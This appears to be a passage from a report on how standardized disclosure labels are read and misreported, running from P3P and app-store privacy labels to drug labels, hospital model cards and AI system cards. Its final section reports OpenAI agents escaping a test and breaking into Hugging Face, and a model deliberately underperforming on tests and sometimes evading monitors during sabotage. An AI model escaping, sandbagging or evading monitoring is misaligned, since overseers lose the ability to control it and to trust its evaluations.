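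A table did lead more people to make a well-founded choice in the bank experiment, but every bank a person saw there used the same format, so Neptune couldn't look better than Mars through better design. Waldman's companies competed on appearance as well as on practices. This is a strong argument for having all companies use the same format. If one AI company adopts an attractive safety table and its rivals don't, customers may trust that company more because of the table, regardless of the figures in it.

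Companies have commercial reasons to compete in this way. Ohio State University's *Online privacy notices* describes a field study at a financial services firm in which prominently displaying detailed privacy protections caused a significant drop in enrollment. In online experiments, the researchers found that a firm could avoid such losses by adding signs of benevolence to its notice. Perhaps the details reminded customers of dangers they hadn't been thinking about, and the friendlier wording reassured them. Whatever the explanation, a company has a reason to sound warm when it can choose its tone, and a shared table gives it less room to do so.

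A feeling of understanding can have a similar effect. *Translating policy transparency into policy understanding and policy support*, a survey experiment about government policies, found that support was highest among people who felt they understood a policy best but actually understood it least. If AI documentation works the same way, the customers most reassured by a safety summary could be those who have misread it.

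### Labels for devices and AI

A label can combine fixed rows with layers. In *Ask the Experts*, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) designed such a label for internet-connected devices like smart speakers and security cameras. They asked 22 privacy and security experts, over three rounds, which facts a shopper should know. The first layer, meant for the packaging or the product's web page, had the facts the experts thought most critical for conveying risk. The second layer had the rest, which shoppers could reach through a link or QR code.

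This design addresses two weaknesses of layered privacy notices. The manufacturer doesn't decide what goes on the first layer, and both layers have set entries, so a shopper can look for the same fact on two different cameras. But the researchers tested it in interviews with only 15 consumers, which was enough to improve the design but not to show whether shoppers would scan the code or understand what they found.

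In 2021, Emami-Naeini and colleagues reported a follow-up survey of 1,371 people that tested the label's individual entries. People generally recognized the riskier entries as riskier, such as one saying the device's maker sold their data. But their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they saw, sometimes because the safer option sounded less convenient. An AI agent that asked for approval before every action would probably face the same resistance.

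Experiments on labels for AI have mostly been about trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied a simple mark showing that an AI system had passed an audit, using interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302. The mark made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, the researchers found that such marks could ease worries about privacy and data protection but were less suited to worries about how well a system performs.

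The extra trust is good only if the system deserves it. To find out, researchers would have to put the mark on both safe and unsafe systems and check whether people could tell them apart. Readers who see only a mark have almost nothing to judge by. With the bank table, they could at least see which row worried them.

A symbol may also fail to convey even its basic meaning. Cranor's group interviewed 48 people about the small icon that advertisers use to mark ads based on a person's browsing. Most didn't recognize it, some thought it would lead to more ads, and none realized that clicking it opened a page where they could opt out.

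People would probably read too much into a badge on an AI product. From 2028, for example, a large developer could pass its yearly Illinois audit, which covers only its safety framework, and put a badge on its chatbot. Someone asking that chatbot about a child's fever might reasonably take the badge to mean that its medical answers are reliable. A table row reading "Accuracy of medical answers: Not audited" would at least correct that impression.

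Unlike real labels, the tables in the experiments were certain to be accurate, because Mars, Mercury and Neptune were fictional. If a table listed something as not shared by Mars, that was true.

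## Are labels accurate when companies fill them in themselves?

When companies have filled in standard labels that nobody checked, many of the entries have been wrong. The best-documented cases are P3P, the format websites used to encode their privacy policies, and the privacy labels in Apple's and Google's app stores.

### How P3P's codes worked

Besides its full P3P policy, a website could send a short summary with each cookie, a small file stored in a visitor's browser. The summary was a string of mostly three-letter codes. FIN meant financial information, TEL meant the company might use the data for telemarketing, and IND meant it kept the data indefinitely. An added "o", as in TELo, meant people could opt out.

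A website's summary needed at least one code for each of five subjects: the kinds of data collected, what the data was used for, who received it, how long the company kept it, and whether people could see their own records. This didn't apply to websites that declared they collected nothing identifying. The codes covered only what a company did, so leaving one out amounted to saying that the company didn't follow that practice.

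In August 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected these summaries from 33,139 websites for *Token Attempt* (2010). They used a program to check for invalid codes, missing required codes and codes that contradicted each other, and found errors at 11,176 websites, or 34 percent. The share falls to 24 percent if each domain counts only once, because some companies repeated the same mistake across many websites. The program could catch only these kinds of errors, so the real number of inaccurate summaries was probably higher.

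The standard also required a full P3P policy behind every short summary, but 79 percent of the websites published a summary without one.

### Why a made-up code worked better than an honest one

Internet Explorer gave websites a reason to publish bad summaries. Versions 6, 7 and 8 used the codes to decide which third-party cookies to accept. These are cookies from a company other than the one whose website the person is visiting, often an advertiser. The default settings worked like this:

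| What came with the third-party cookie | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| No summary | Blocked the cookie |
| A summary admitting that the company collected identifying data and offered no choice | Blocked the cookie |
| A summary that sounded protective, whether true or false | Accepted the cookie |
| A made-up word | Accepted the cookie |

The browser only searched for combinations of codes that it classified as bad. It ignored codes it didn't recognize and never checked whether required ones were missing. Amazon's entire summary was the made-up code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's was "HONK". About 98 percent of the summaries with errors got past the default filter.

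Some website managers probably didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Microsoft's own support site recommended an incomplete summary as a fix for a technical problem, and Leon and colleagues found 2,756 copies of it. A blog post on O'Reilly's website offered another summary that "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". This summary appeared 4,360 times and contained none of the errors the program looked for. The researchers checked 30 of the websites that used it and couldn't find a privacy policy at 15 of them. None of the other 15 policies properly matched the codes. All 30 websites would have passed a check that the form was filled in correctly.

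Certification didn't help either. TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 of the websites that sent summaries, and 134 of those summaries (34 percent) had errors, the same rate as for websites in general. According to Cranor, TRUSTe acknowledged that it didn't check P3P in its routine reviews.

Cranor blames P3P's failure mainly on weak incentives and a lack of enforcement. By the time the standard came out in 2002, government pressure had eased and the industry had largely lost interest. Internet Explorer then gave advertisers a strong reason to publish a summary but no reason to make it accurate. She warns that any new standard that rewards participation will also tempt companies to misrepresent what they do.

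The same could happen with AI if a hospital's purchasing software rejected any model whose safety table showed a high rate of invented facts, but accepted models with that row left blank. Companies would soon learn to leave it blank. Leon and colleagues expected errors to become rarer if Internet Explorer rejected faulty summaries, although they thought companies might switch to errors that are harder to detect.

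### Privacy labels in the app stores

Apple has required privacy labels for new and updated apps since December 2020, and Google made its version mandatory in July 2022. Developers fill in both themselves. Apple said it had not verified the information, according to an early version of *Lalaine*, a study of iPhone apps.

Some researchers have audited the labels by running apps and observing what they did with people's data (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023, in the published version of *Lalaine*; Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024, in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*). Others have compared Google's labels with the apps' privacy policies (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026, in *PrivPRISM*; Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026, in *Disclosure Divergence*).

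| Audit | Apps | Label compared with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 on iPhone | Observed behavior | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 on Android | Observed behavior | 81% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Privacy policy | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other Android apps | Privacy policy | 61% |
| Khatun and colleagues | 6,051 on Android | Privacy policy | Over 90% |

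These figures are less comparable than they look. Xiao and colleagues ran each app for about three minutes and recorded what it sent over the internet. Most of the mislabeled apps left out at least one kind of data entirely, and many gave the wrong purpose for collecting it. But the researchers had chosen apps that seemed likely to have problems. When they tested 400 of the apps they had passed over, only 9.75 percent had wrong labels. Those apps made up nearly half of their collection, so the rate for the whole collection was probably closer to 40 percent than 67. (Their tool also missed about a quarter of the mislabeled apps in a manual check, which would push the figure back up.)

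Arkalakis and colleagues counted any data that an app accessed or shared without disclosing it, but Google's rules allow some of this. Developers don't have to declare data that stays on the phone, or data that the app sends away but processes only briefly. They also don't have to declare sharing data with a service provider or with the user's consent. Some of the 81 percent may therefore have followed the rules. Their labels could still mislead people, but fixing that would require changing the rules.

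The comparisons with privacy policies can't show whether the label or the policy is wrong. Khatun and colleagues used an AI model to read each policy and sort its contents into 14 kinds of data, for both collection and sharing, so each app had 28 entries that could disagree with its label. If the AI model misread 5 percent of the entries at random, about three-quarters of apps would have at least one false mismatch. Their finding that about a third of the entries disagreed is therefore more informative than the 90 percent figure. In most of the disagreements, the policy disclosed something that the label left out.

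Silva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined the games' code. The privacy policies disclosed 66.8 percent of the sensitive data that the code could request, such as location and financial information, while the labels disclosed only 36.4 percent. Neither figure is exact, because some of that code may never run, but the labels were clearly less complete than the policies. This is a problem for any layered document, because people who read only the first layer get worse information.

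Ordinary users probably won't catch these errors. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Zhang and colleagues interviewed iPhone users, one of the problems they found was a lack of awareness that the labels existed.

### Lies, mistakes and old entries

A wrong entry can be a deliberate misstatement, an honest mistake or a statement that used to be true. Each needs a different remedy.

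"AMZN" is hard to see as an honest mistake. A Brazilian bank's app is a less clear case. Its label listed only identifiers and diagnostic data, but when people opened the app, it sent them to a web page and put their precise location in the URL. Apple didn't require developers to declare data collected after an app sends someone to a browser, so the bank may not have broken any rule. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that passed on personal data in this way. Penalties can discourage lying, but to stop this, Apple would have to require developers to declare such data.

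Honest mistakes are common too. Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone developers, many of whom misunderstood the labeling process. According to Balash and colleagues, this led them to declare too little data in some cases and too much in others. Declaring too much is good evidence of an honest mistake, since developers have little reason to make their apps look worse than they are. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1.1 million Android apps, also found both kinds of error.

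Many mistakes come from code that the developer didn't write. Apps often include ready-made components for advertising or measuring use, and the developer has to declare whatever those components collect. Xiao and colleagues checked the instructions that the makers of 18 popular components gave developers for filling in Apple's label, and found that 11 sets were incomplete, wrong or vague. One component, Flurry Analytics, collected precise location by default in 76 of the mislabeled apps, but its maker didn't suggest declaring location. Correcting the instructions would do more good than fining those developers.

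AI deployers would be in the same position. A clinic that published a label for its chatbot would depend on the model's maker to tell it whether anyone trains on patients' conversations. If the maker's documentation were unclear, as Anthropic's is on user data, every clinic that relied on it could make the same mistake on its label.

Labels also go out of date. Balash and colleagues tracked about 1.6 million iPhone apps from July 2021 to October 2022. By the end, more than 1.1 million had labels, but only 18,698 had changed them during the study. Some of the unchanged labels were surely still accurate because the apps collected the same data as before. The researchers didn't test this, but they suspect developers treat the label as something to "set once". A date and version number on each entry would help, as would a rule that the company review the label whenever the product changes. Anthropic's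 July card for Claude Opus 5 needs a dated note of this kind, since the company raised its estimate of the alignment risk a month later.

It can be difficult for outsiders to tell these causes apart. Hulu's P3P summary contained a misspelled code, which was almost certainly an accident. Hulu also declared in the summary that it linked no identifying data to its cookies, contradicting its own privacy policy. The false declaration could have been a lie, a misunderstanding or an old entry. One way to find out more is to report the error and see whether the company corrects it.

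### Blank rows in AI documentation

A more basic problem with AI documentation has been that companies and developers leave sections empty. Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. About three-quarters of the cards had something in the training section. Fewer than a fifth had anything on limitations or on evaluation, and only about 2 percent covered environmental impact.

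The researchers collected those cards in 2022, and many came from individuals or small teams with no legal duty to write anything. Frontier developers now write hundreds of pages, so a better measure for them is whether they disclose particular facts.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, which cover how the company builds its model, the model itself, and its use after release. In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, so the lower average doesn't mean that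 every company had become more secretive.

The index scores disclosure, so a company that reports a terrible safety result can earn the same point as one that reports an excellent result. The researchers also don't test whether the information is true. A high score is a good sign that a company has filled in the rows, but the entries may still be inaccurate, as they were in the P3P summaries from O'Reilly's website.

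### Are false entries easier to punish?

Defenders of standard tables can reply that a false entry is at least easier to catch than a vague paragraph. If a label says that an app doesn't collect location, one recording of the app sending out coordinates proves it wrong, but almost nothing could disprove "we may share your information with partners". When policies used such phrases, Khatun and colleagues had to assume that the company shared every kind of data it collected.

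P3P supports the first half of this argument. Its fixed codes let a small team check more than 33,000 websites by computer, and publishing the results changed some companies' behavior. Cranor reports that Microsoft's bad advice disappeared from its support site shortly afterward. Amazon replaced its made-up code with a summary that appeared valid. Facebook replaced its codes with a sentence beginning "Facebook does not have a P3P policy", which Internet Explorer also accepted.

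As of June 2012, no regulator had taken public action against anyone over P3P, even though regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a legally binding statement to consumers. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) replied on a mailing list to a proposal to add a code to a summary that basically meant "just kidding". She wrote that many people thought the Federal Trade Commission would consider this deceptive.

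Private lawsuits got a little further. Customers sued Amazon in March 2011 over its made-up code, but a judge dismissed the case that December, largely because the customers hadn't alleged any harm. They revised their complaint, and in June 2012 the judge let one claim go ahead. In 2015, lawyers suing Facebook over its tracking of users filed Leon and colleagues' audit as an exhibit.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The European Commission can fine a company under the EU AI Act for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information. These rules would be easier to enforce against specific entries than against general claims. A company can defend "the risk is low" as a reasonable judgment, but it would have more trouble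 defending a refusal rate that nobody else could reproduce on the same test.

Outsiders can't check every row this way. Some companies stated on their labels that they didn't link data to people's identities, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this because linking usually happens on the companies' own servers. It is equally hard for outsiders to see whether an AI company trains on its customers' conversations, so a standard row for this would be only as reliable as the company's word unless somebody could inspect its records.

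## Do professional readers use documents differently?

Consumers tend to stop at the first page of a privacy notice, but auditors, regulators and corporate buyers are paid to read. Researchers have tested professionals much less than consumers. The evidence suggests that some professionals need the full text and use it, while others lack the time or the knowledge of AI to use it. Even careful readers can't do much with a document that leaves out the results.

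### Who reads the long version?

*In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (Hintze, 2017) argues that campaigns to shorten privacy policies for consumers have the wrong priorities. Consumers rarely read the policies, whether long or short, but regulators, journalists, researchers and advocates do, and they can investigate or embarrass a company whose policy is vague. Consumers therefore benefit from details they have never read. Hintze used to be Microsoft's chief privacy counsel, so he is partly defending his own profession's work, but one of the essay's examples supports his argument well.

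In 2012, Google combined more than 60 privacy statements into one and cut many of the details about individual services. The Article 29 Working Party, which had endorsed layered notices eight years earlier, told Google to explain what it did with data in each service. The Dutch regulator then concluded that Google wasn't properly informing its users, and the French regulator fined it €150,000. Many consumers would probably have found the new statement an improvement, but the regulators were looking for particular facts and noticed they were missing.

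Investigators also need facts that a form's designers didn't anticipate. Hintze imagines a flashlight app that secretly records everything the user types. The app would seem to collect nothing on a short standard notice drafted for mobile apps in 2013, because the notice's list didn't include keystrokes.

Hintze also criticizes the standard form that American banks adopted after the shopping mall experiment for being so brief that notices from different banks look almost identical, and for revealing very little about what a bank does with data internally. But Hintze cites unpublished work by Cranor and colleagues suggesting that a computer comparing thousands of these forms can find real differences. A standardized format may therefore be more useful to a professional with the right software than to someone reading a single notice.

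Hintze gives examples of professionals reading long policies but no measurements of how often they do so or how much they understand, which weakens the argument. Hintze compares privacy policies to the long reports that public companies file for investors. Most individual investors don't read those either, but the people who invest on their behalf do. Lehavy, Li and Merkley (2011) found that more analysts followed companies whose reports were hard to read, but that their forecasts for those companies were less accurate and varied more. Complicated businesses are probably harder both to describe and to forecast, so the writing may not be the cause. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that professionals are unaffected by bad prose. Hintze doesn't defend bad prose, and says a long statement is often necessary but not sufficient.

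### What a company learns by writing

A disclosure can also be useful before anyone reads it. Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, argued this about bank privacy notices in *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law* (2002). To write the notices, many banks had to find out, often for the first time, how customers' data moved between departments and to other companies. Swire concluded from conversations with people in the industry that many banks had discovered practices they then decided to change. One public example was Bank of America, which stopped sharing customers' information with outside companies.

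Shoppers in the mall experiment found this kind of notice very hard to understand. If Swire is right, the notices protected some customers even though they failed as explanations. But his evidence is mostly private conversations, and he had worked on privacy policy in the administration that enacted the law.

In Hintze's example, several teams at a company each decide to collect a little more data, and each decision looks harmless. The combined risk becomes obvious only when somebody has to describe all the decisions in one document. Writing a short statement of principles wouldn't reveal the risk, because its writer doesn't need to know the details. The same would apply to an AI company that published only a label. This is a good reason to write the full record first and take the short version from it.

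Researchers have also studied the people who write AI documentation. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat and colleagues found a substantial gap between real model cards and the format Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. They built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the card while developing a model, particularly the sections on ethics. A laboratory study suggested that the tool would improve documentation, but it didn't test whether readers of the better cards made better decisions or whether the models became safer.

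Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 documentation formats and found that only eight came with any empirical evidence about their use. They also found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance.

### One drug, several documents

Medicine labeling is the closest working example of one body of evidence being written up for different kinds of reader. American prescription drugs come with full prescribing information for professionals, which has 17 numbered sections in the current format. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced a summary for newer drugs, called Highlights, which is normally limited to half a page. Many drugs also have a separate leaflet for patients.

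The Highlights are a good model for a first layer. Their headings are standard, and the entries cite the detailed sections by number. They open with a warning that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug safely and effectively. They also list recent major changes to the label, with dates. Drug companies draft their labels, but the FDA must approve them, so the summary doesn't depend only on the company's judgment.

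Doctors are the main readers of the Highlights, so the FDA evidently didn't expect even trained professionals to read a whole label every time. It developed the format using focus groups, a national survey of physicians, a public meeting and written comments. These showed which sections doctors used most and what they wanted changed. They are weaker evidence that doctors prescribe better with the Highlights, and in the mall experiment people's opinions of a format were a poor indicator of how well they understood it.

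The full prescribing information can leave out important facts too. *Lost in Transmission* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2009) gives the example of a sleeping pill called Lunesta. Its label described the drug as superior to a placebo but didn't give the size of the difference. The FDA's review did give it. On average, people taking Lunesta fell asleep 15 minutes faster and slept 37 minutes longer. The review was public, but few doctors will read its 403 pages. The executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5 has the same fault where it gives the model's rank on malicious requests without the refusal rate.

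Patient leaflets have been tested more directly. In *Usability of FDA-Approved Medication Guides* (2012), Wolf and colleagues gave 449 adults some of the leaflets that the FDA requires for drugs with serious risks, and they answered only about 53 percent of the questions correctly. In the EU, drug companies have to consult patients about a leaflet before approval. Under the European Commission's guideline, 90 percent of the people in a test should be able to find a piece of information, and 90 percent of those should understand it. A typical test has 20 people, of whom 16 have to find and understand the answer to each question. A test that small can't measure a leaflet's quality precisely, but it can reveal a heading that nobody understands.

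Schwartz and Woloshin also designed a drug facts box, a one-page table showing what happens to people with and without a drug. They and a colleague tested it in two randomized trials, reported in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). All 450 participants, who were American adults, saw real advertisements for two drugs. Half also got the usual page of small print, and the others got drug facts boxes instead. One trial, with 231 people, used two heartburn drugs. The other, with 219, used a statin and another drug for preventing heart attacks and strokes.

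| Result | Drug facts box | Usual small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Chose the more effective heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew the size of the statin's benefit | 72% | 9% |

Of the people who got the small print, 65 percent overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

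These effects are much larger than most of those in the privacy experiments, and unlike many privacy labels, the box changed what people said they would choose. This is partly because drug advertisements usually lacked figures on how well the drug worked. The box added those figures and improved the layout, and the trials can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also told people to imagine that both heartburn drugs were free, which made the choice simpler than most real ones.

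The participants were ordinary adults, so the trials don't show how doctors would use the box. The trials may still be relevant to professionals who have to choose an AI product without AI expertise. For example, a town's finance officer buying a chatbot has about as much training in reading safety tests as a patient has in reading drug trials.

### Model cards in American hospitals

The US government has tried requiring AI documentation for professionals. Since January 2025, certified health record software that includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to provide 31 facts about the tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks and how well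 it works. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had to describe these facts in plain language, but could display them or put them behind a link.

The requirement lapses on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed dropping it in December 2025 and finalized the change in October 2026. Developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools ends with it. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole package at $1.55 billion. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers will have more time to support healthcare providers' technological needs.

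One of ONC's reasons was that hardly anybody seemed to use the cards. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), it reported no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at even one of the facts, and no evidence that the cards had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC had once estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it concluded that the expected benefits weren't appearing.

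This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the cards had been available for less than a year and a lack of public evidence could mean that nobody was counting. ONC cited detailed usage figures for another software feature, including 66 million medications that one company's customers had reconciled (checked against a patient's other records), but gave no such figures for the model cards. The claim that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards came from software developers, who had to pay to comply with the rule.

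Clinicians probably rarely open the cards while treating patients, but a hospital normally decides whether to use a tool months before a nurse sees its first alert. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the requirement, and that some commenters said the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A card could therefore be more useful if a few people read it before signing a contract than if many nurses click on it later.

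A reader's role affects whether they can act on what they read. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. If a model card had listed the tool's output as "predicted healthcare costs", a purchasing committee would have had reason to ask whether costs were a good measure of need, though we can only guess whether it would have asked. A nurse on a night shift could have read the same words and been unable to act on them.

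California also objected that hospitals wanted this kind of information. In a state inquiry that began in August 2022, many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and they generally had little insight into how the tools worked. The department also cited a March 2025 member survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and healthcare group. Of more than 150 respondents, about 90 percent rated transparency as important. Healthcare Dive reports that healthcare provider groups also objected to the change.

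All this is better evidence of demand for the cards than of their use. The California inquiry began more than two years before the cards became mandatory, and people can say in a survey that transparency is important whether or not they would use a card. To find out whether the cards worked, researchers would have had to follow purchasing committees and record whether a card led them to reject a tool, ask for more tests or change how they used it. From December 28, hospitals that want the 31 facts can still require them in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist.

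### What happens when governments buy AI

The best recent evidence on professional buyers is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The Coalition is a group of public agencies, not the research organization GovAI. The FactSheet is a standard set of 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments can ask vendors, and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

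The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, and had two experts score 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, often for answers like "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

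Some of the figures vendors provided were useless to a careful buyer. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products or repeat the tests.

Every vendor had answered the same questions, so this is a warning about standardized formats. The bank table left room for little more than "yes" or "no", whereas the FactSheet gives vendors a blank text box. Questions about performance need to specify the test and ask for a number, or companies can answer with adjectives. The FactSheet is also voluntary and often public, and the Coalition's searchable registry of completed FactSheets serves as a marketplace. Some vendors openly treated the FactSheet as advertising, including one that said completing it was a way to "maximize the eyeballs".

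The buyers didn't all want the same thing either. An AI program manager at a large city was always thinking about training data. A finance specialist at a much smaller city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Vendors and agencies said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. So a 200-page system card would serve some professional readers poorly, even though reading it would be part of their job.

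Unlike most consumers, these buyers could ask the vendor to explain its answers. Kuehnert and colleagues found that FactSheets worked better for starting a conversation than for evaluating a product. If a vendor wrote that it controlled bias through "a mandatory human review process", an agency could ask who did the reviewing and what they checked. One privacy specialist thought a vendor had been willing to give an imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha.'" A vague answer is less harmful if the reader recognizes it as vague and can ask the vendor about it. But spotting vague answers and following up on them takes time and some knowledge of AI, which small agencies are often short of.

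The study has limits. The researchers took part in the Coalition's meetings as volunteers, which gave them a good understanding of its work but may have made them more sympathetic to it. They also scored the documents themselves and didn't test whether buyers understood the documents. The interviews show what buyers and vendors said they did, which may differ from what they did during purchases.

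Another option is to let readers explore a model for themselves. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested cards that let people try out a language model while reading about it. They first consulted experts, then watched analysts who used such models without formal training in machine learning. Across both stages, 30 participants talked through their reactions as they used the cards. The researchers turned this feedback into design guidelines on subjects such as guidance, skepticism and trust. They didn't test comprehension, so it is unclear whether people learned more from the interactive cards. The idea suits deployers, who could try their own customers' questions instead of relying on an average from someone else's test.

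Some deployers write their own documentation. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) reports that the ICT school at Fontys, a Dutch university, found AI companies' system cards better at satisfying regulators than at helping an institution choose a model. The school wrote its own cards, which it uses to decide who gets access to which models and to show students each model's costs, privacy implications and recommended uses when they pick one. It has not yet tested whether the cards help students make better choices, but plans to.

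Auditors are the least studied of these readers. According to *PASTA* (2026), which proposes a system for checking whether AI products comply with several laws at once, documentation is the primary source of evidence in most regulatory audits. But existing templates emphasize technical capabilities over legal obligations, so an auditor may have to piece together the answer to a legal question from pages written for engineers.

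None of these studies gave a frontier system card to an auditor, a regulator or a company choosing a model and measured what they found, understood or decided. The closest ones are about chatbots for city halls, sepsis alerts and language models from 2022 or earlier. Their results may not apply well to frontier system cards, because a typical FactSheet has too few numbers and a frontier card has hundreds. A buyer with a FactSheet has to get the vendor to run or share a test, while a buyer with a system card has to find the right test and judge whether it resembles their own product. Doctors have years of training for that kind of judgment, and a regulator has checked the label before they see it, but a deployer reading a system card usually has neither the training nor the regulator's check.

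## How can outsiders check what the public version leaves out?

No regulator routinely checks a system card the way the FDA checks a drug label. If companies write separate versions for different readers, some of those versions will be confidential. Readers who have only the public version then have to ask whether the confidential material exists, whether it agrees with what they have read, and whether anyone competent has examined it.

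Outsiders can sometimes spot a gap by comparing what a company published with what it promised. To find out whether the unpublished material is sound, they need someone who has access to it and is free to disagree with the company in public. At the moment, the companies mostly decide who gets access and what they see.

### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

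In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The most striking omission was loss of control, because OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test that summer and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

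OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how those practices align with specific legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's promise was less definite than the complaint suggests. In the newer framework, the company committed to publishing "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", which isn't quite a commitment to publish the tier. It also called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and set none for harmful manipulation, so it had no tier to publish for that risk.

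The complaint is still serious. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a large developer's transparency report must include the results of its risk assessments, although the company can put them in its system card. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, California's law seems to require a public summary of the result. If it didn't, it departed from its own framework, which the law also forbids. OpenAI's best defense is probably that it published a summary under other headings, because the Astra card has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

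Those pages contain a lot of evidence, but a tier would have told readers what OpenAI concluded from it. The framework describes the loss-of-control tiers roughly like this:

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks, but below expert humans | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
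| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI got these results largely by telling the model to evade monitoring, but they are still relevant because the tiers describe what a model is capable of. Since "sometimes" falls short of "reliably", a reader could argue for either Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI could have said which tier it believed applied without giving an attacker anything useful.

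Nobody appears to have ruled publicly on the claim since. OpenAI listed six changes to the Astra card by September 29, and none added tiers. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, lists capability assessments for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is the one part of the loss-of-control tiers that OpenAI doesn't call exploratory, so that assessment covers some of what was missing. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's Attorney General enforces SB 53, so the Midas Project can publicize a violation but can't punish one.

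### What it took to notice

The Astra card opens with a seven-point safety overview, in which OpenAI measures the model against the Preparedness Framework and doesn't mention a newer framework. Someone who read only the overview would have had no reason to suspect a gap. To notice it, a reader had to know that the newer framework existed, that SB 53 made it binding, and that its risk categories differed from those in the card. Then she had to search three system cards for something that wasn't there. The search takes a few minutes, but a busy deployer lacks the background knowledge of a nonprofit that watches AI companies.

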